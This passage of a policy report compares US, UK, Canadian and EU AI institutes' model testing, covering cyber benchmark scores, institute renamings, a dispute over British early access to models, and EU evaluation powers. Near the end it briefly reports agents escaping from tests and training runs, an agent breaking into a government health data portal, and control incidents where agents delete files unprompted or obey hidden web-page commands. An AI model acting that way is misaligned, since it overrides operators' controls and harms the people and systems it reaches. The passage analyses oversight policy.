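Even on the same benchmark, a model's score can differ slightly between reports. GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent on ExploitBench in the joint assessment and 21.4 per cent, with a standard error of 0.9, in CAISI's own report from the same month. The institutes did not explain the difference, which is about a third of the eight-point lead they reported for Kimi K3 over GLM-5.2.

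The institutes published the assessment under both names without saying which of them ran each test. Two separate reports would have been more useful for tracing influence. If each institute had first tested Kimi K3 on its own, outsiders could have seen whether the two agreed before they discussed their results.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

Both governments have also published results for two advanced American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. UK AISI used them to measure how fast AI is improving at hacking. Its paper *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an earlier estimate of 8 months. This raises the implied growth in task length over a year from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded even the faster trend.

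CAISI did not publish a separate assessment of this kind for either model, but it included their scores as baselines in its report on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. GPT-5.5 solved about 71 per cent of CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 46 per cent for Opus 4.6, which was only about two months older. This supports the British finding of a sudden improvement.

Whether Mythos Preview looks like a better hacker than GPT-5.5 depends on which of CAISI's tests is used. Mythos Preview beat GPT-5.5 by 57.2 to 40.7 per cent on ExploitBench, far more than chance would explain. GPT-5.5 led by 70.5 to 65.6 per cent on the hacking challenges, but the standard error of that difference is about 4 points, so the two could be equally good. An ally that adopted only ExploitBench would probably consider Mythos Preview more dangerous, but it would have little reason to rank either model above the other if it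 adopted only the challenges.

CAISI tested both American models with the developers' outer safeguards switched off. The public versions have those safeguards on, so the scores measure what the models can do rather than what an ordinary user could make them do.

### What stays unpublished

CAISI published less as 2026 went on. In June the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 still appeared in July, but by November the centre had stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026).

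The White House finished its own framework for testing advanced models by early August. Companies may give the government access up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework is confidential and that nobody has to publish the results or say who took part. OpenAI's chief executive said his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra. UK AISI also tested Astra before release, but without seeing the American framework, outsiders can't tell whether the two governments looked for the same dangers or used the same thresholds.

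The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for documents about the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Governments publish least about their tests of unreleased American models, which probably makes allies look more independent than they are. To test one of these models, an ally needs the developer's consent and sometimes Washington's, so it has more reason to follow American methods. Most of the detailed comparisons are about Chinese open-weight models, which Britain can test without American permission. Secrecy could also make allies look less independent than they are, if one has privately rejected an American test or threshold.

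CAISI also concentrates on China less than its published record suggests. The White House told it to publish evaluations of Chinese models and later, reportedly, to stop reporting on leading models, so it could be doing more work on American models than it publishes. Britain also withholds some results. It published its 2025 estimates of the open-weight gap only in a summary the following year.

Some American tests now reach the public through companies. In October 2026 Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark developed with the renamed American centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the benchmark has 600 questions about work with both beneficial and harmful uses, and that Scale tested about 30 models on it. The best model answered about 67 per cent of the questions correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised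 that a question could be dangerous.

Scale is holding back the questions, so an allied institute would need access to them before it could check the answers or adapt the test. Without that access, an institute that used the published scores would have to trust Scale and the American centre.

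## What happened when American and allied interests parted

If an allied institute follows the United States, it should change its standards when Washington changes course, even when the reason is American politics. President Trump's second term has provided several chances to test this. His government renamed the American institute, gave it new aims, and in September 2026 reportedly tried to keep new American models away from British testers.

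### Changes of name

Peter Kyle, Britain's technology secretary, replaced "safety" with "security" in the British institute's name on 14 February 2025. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the new name fitted what most people would expect of the institute, and that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech. In a written statement to the UK Parliament, he added that their work did not focus on bias or discrimination either, and presented their priorities as unchanged. The government also planned a new team to study criminal uses of AI, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*.

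In June 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also removed "safety" from the American institute's name. He complained that national security had become a cover for "censorship and regulations". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute's main role stayed more or less the same. The Network dropped "safety" from its name that December.

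If Britain was simply following the United States, it must have anticipated a decision that the United States had not yet announced. Kyle spoke 25 days after Trump took office and three days after both governments declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Kyle and Lutnick both distanced their institutes from arguments about speech, which is an odd emphasis because the institutes test models for help with hacking and weapons.

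But Britain also had its own reasons for the new name. Kyle's statement tied the change to national security and crime, which were already priorities for his government. The best evidence on whether Britain was anticipating American wishes would be the date when its officials began planning the change. If they started before the American election in November 2024, anticipation would be much less likely.

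The institutes' new names are poor evidence of what they test for. In 2024, when both still had "safety" in their names, the two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet for dangerous skills in biology and hacking, and they have continued to test for the same dangers.

Other members did not drop the word "safety" from the names of their own institutes. Canada, Japan and Singapore still use it, and Australia chose it for its new institute in November 2025, after both Britain and the United States had dropped it. Renaming an institute is easy, so a government that wanted to please Washington could have done it.

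That makes the Network's change of name harder to explain. The members may have wanted a name that the Americans could accept, and also one that suited members such as the EU's AI Office, which was never called a safety institute.

The American switch to "super intelligence" is a cleaner test. Trump's order tells federal agencies not to "acknowledge" the older term where avoidable, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. UK AISI has not followed. In October 2026 it referred to the American centre by its new name but called its own subject "frontier AI".

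Researchers were using "superintelligence" for AI that outdoes people at everything long before Trump's order, so Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, may not have been following the Americans when he spoke that month of "the age of super intelligence". The official transcript does spell it as two words, as the Americans do, but Narayan also said "artificial intelligence" throughout his speech.

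### What each government wants from its institute

In February 2026, NIST said that CAISI takes part in the Network to advance practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". One of CAISI's focus areas, according to a presentation by NIST (2026) the next month, was shaping the international environment so that people abroad adopt American AI.

The centre's current mandate goes further by directing it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and to help "ensure U.S. dominance of international SI standards", according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

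In the mandate, the United States openly says that it wants others to use its standards. This is part of the evidence that Simmons and colleagues require to establish pressure, but it doesn't show that anyone has given in.

Most of the Network's guidance is about procedure, and it's also hard to see how a rule about error margins could reflect American values. American aims matter more for thresholds that define which models are too dangerous to release. A government that opposes foreign regulation has a reason to keep such thresholds out of a shared text. The July guidance contains none, which suited the Americans, but other members may also have preferred to make that decision themselves.

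In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, British minister Narayan (2026) called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority" and said he expected UK AISI to have a significant role in shaping technical standards. When a journalist asked whether British safeguards were futile without closer alignment with the United States, he answered "where aligned, good", but said that Britain would go further where it needed to (LBC, *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*).

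Britain therefore wants to lead as well as to be independent. If UK AISI succeeds, smaller members will have another source of standards to borrow from, but may be no more likely to develop their own.

### The dispute over early access

By the spring of 2026 CAISI had good access to American models. In May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, after renegotiating its earlier ones to match the new administration's instructions. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers frequently gave it versions of their models with weaker safeguards or none. The agreements allow testing in classified environments.

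UK AISI had good access too. In June a minister told the House of Lords that it was one of only a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable, two of Anthropic's most advanced models, before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Then in September Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, described this as a first. According to Mint, Politico reported on 24 September that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back new models until American agencies had tested them.

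On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind. The White House, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). In a speech the next day, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said that Britain had been working with the US government and the developers to "retain" early access.

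Some of these claims have much better support than others:

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| UK AISI had Mythos and Fable before release | A British minister, in Parliament |
| It did not have Mythos 5.1 before release | UK AISI's director, in a letter to a parliamentary committee |
| The White House asked two companies to hold new models back | Two unnamed sources, one of them a senior US official, and later an unnamed British official |
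| It wanted to secure American systems first | The unnamed US official |
| It withdrew the request | The Telegraph, with partial support from Narayan's speech |
| UK AISI is testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Narayan, in the same speech |

It is unclear whether the request led Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that it did, but the model came out more than three weeks before anyone reported the request, and the date of the request is not public. Business Standard reports that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which is another possible reason for withholding the model.

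ITPro linked the request to three models that came out on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Neither company confirmed this.

It is also unclear how much American policy had changed. The unnamed official told Politico that the policy had been to review every new frontier model first. Yet UK AISI had tested Mythos, Fable and GPT-6 Astra before their release. Both could be true if the Americans had always gone first but had previously finished early enough for the British to test the models before release, in which case the new part of the policy was the longer wait.

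Cavanaugh and Camilleri write in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that the British got their access back after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so the interruption may have been longer or shorter. Ministers never confirmed any wider loss of access (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). In his speech, Narayan named only one model, Gemini 4 Argon, which comes from Google, and Google was not one of the two companies in the reported request. The speech therefore does not establish that UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

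### How access could change a standard

An institute without access to a model has to rely on someone else's test results. Suppose, with invented thresholds and scores, that Britain wants extra precautions for any model that completes 25 of the 32 steps in its simulated network attack. The Americans test a new model first and report that it solved 60 per cent of a private set of hacking tasks. Nobody can convert that percentage into steps, because a model's relative performance can differ between the two kinds of test. DeepSeek V4 Pro looked two months further behind on the British simulation than on short tasks.

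Britain could wait for the model's release and test it then. It could also write a new rule based on the American score, such as requiring extra precautions above 50 per cent. If it wrote that rule, it would be adopting an American benchmark and procedure without anyone asking it to, and it would have to fit its threshold to them.

If British testers waited, they would usually be testing the public version with its safeguards in place, so they might rate the model less dangerous than CAISI did only because the model refused to answer.

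Even a short delay could make the institutes' tests more alike. If the American review took 24 of the 30 days that the White House framework allows before release, an ally would have 6 days left. An institute whose full set of tests takes 15 days would have to drop more than half of them. It would probably drop those needing the most human work, such as experts trying to get past a model's safeguards, and keep the automated benchmarks. The benchmarks are the tests most likely to resemble American ones, because many are public and institutes can run them with the same software.

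An ally that relies on American results also depends on the people who produce them. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the American centre has no permanent head and a budget of 10 million dollars, less than the 15 million Delo gives. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. Critics worry that findings could be changed or suppressed to please the technology industry. Others think the centre could gain influence and money by being closer to the president. An ally that could not test the model itself would struggle to notice if someone had softened a result.

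Access could lead an ally to adopt American standards in this way, but the events of September and October do not show that it did. The reported request was about who tested a model first. None of the news reports mentions a demand that Britain change its tests or thresholds, and UK AISI had built its tests before the dispute began. The stated reason was also plausible. According to CNA, Australian officials had disclosed the day before Politico's report that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June. A government might well have wanted to fix its own systems before sharing a more capable model.

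The episode looks most like Gruber's "go-it-alone power", since Britain was worse off even though nobody had threatened it. Britain also could not have copied the White House testing framework, which was confidential, unless the Americans shared it privately.

A private concession remains possible, because neither government has published the terms on which access resumed. If UK AISI now replaced its own cyber range with an American test and gave no technical reason, the dispute would be an obvious explanation. Its use of ExploitBench alongside CAISI is not evidence of a concession, because it had already begun in July.

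### Cooperation with Canada

On 13 October, the day after Narayan's speech, Britain and Canada renewed a partnership between their institutes. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will work on "interoperable standards", share information about advanced models and regularly discuss evaluation methods. They are only "exploring" staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

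Standards can be interoperable without being identical. For instance, Britain might give a model ten attempts at each task and Canada five. If both record the result of every attempt, Canada can calculate its own score from the British data. The two governments also want such standards to help with "recognition" of good security practices. The agreement does not go as far as the Common Criteria arrangement, whose members accept one another's certificates.

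Canada and Britain first announced their partnership in May 2024, which is evidence against reading the agreement as a response to Washington. They also plan to send sensitive information through the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the United States. If Canada ends up using British tests because Britain has more staff, its standards will be independent of the United States but still taken from another country.

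Canada also cannot replace the access to models that Britain stood to lose. Coordinated evaluations still require a model to evaluate, and the leading developers are mostly American. Two academics at the University of Surrey recommend that Britain negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial arrangements, and that it list the loss of access as a national risk. Only an agreement with Washington would protect access to most of the leading models.

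### Global principles and American objections

Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked for more than a bilateral deal. In New York that September he proposed a "single set of global principles and standards" for AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme". Two months later Burnham told a parliamentary committee that he wanted the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four guardrails for it:

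- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the wrong hands.

Like the Network's founding principles, these leave each government to choose its own benchmarks, procedures and thresholds. UK AISI is supposed to supply the detail. Burnham asked it to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, and he offered its expertise to other countries. If they accept, the proposals could spread British methods as 800-2 spread American ones.

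In practice the two governments are closer than their leaders' language suggests. UK AISI hopes to develop good practice with developers rather than impose requirements on them, according to its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). That practice could later become formal standards.

The Trump administration also relies on voluntary commitments, but it has started to add detail to them. On 9 October, seven weeks before Burnham presented his guardrails, its task force announced that developers must report security incidents. In December, companies that had signed the White House accord agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Trump and Burnham both want outsiders to check developers, but they disagree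 about whether governments should agree on international rules.

Their technical staff also kept working on similar problems during the dispute. UK AISI published its views on 12 October and credited its work with the American centre. It warned that risks now appear earlier, while developers are still building a model. Four days later, three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. That was too soon for the Americans to have copied the published British text, though the institutes may have exchanged drafts. It is at least as likely that both countries were responding to the same events, since agents had been escaping from tests and training runs for months.

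The American text defines an "SI control incident" in a way that would be easy to recognise elsewhere. In such an incident, agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's controls. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an attacker's instructions count as instructions. An agent that deletes a company's files on its own initiative to finish a task faster has therefore caused a control incident, but if it deletes them because of a hidden command on a web page, the event is not primarily one. Many people would call both a loss of control, so a British or Canadian text that drew the line in the same place would be good evidence of borrowing, even if it wrote "AI" instead of "SI".

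### What European law can demand

UK AISI can't compel a company to share a model, and Britain would need new legislation to change that, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. By contrast, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model through its AI Office, whether or not the developer agrees. The Commission can do so if the developer's documents are not enough to show compliance with the law, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can request source code, as well as access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means.

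A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to impose these fines since August 2026.

This gives the EU some protection against the kind of request that the White House reportedly made. An American company that withheld a model from European testers to please Washington could face a large fine in Europe. The EU also has less reason to adopt American tests in exchange for access to models.

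The AI Office has the right to test models, but it still needs tasks, software and staff to do so. It ran its part of the Network's agent exercise with a British tool and American code. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and they may bring methods from elsewhere. The EU's code of practice sets out for developers what a sound evaluation requires but does not supply a set of benchmarks.

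The law also mainly covers models already on the European market, whereas UK AISI's early access mattered because it came before release, when a developer could still fix a problem. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so the Commission would probably have had no more right to test it that September than the British did.
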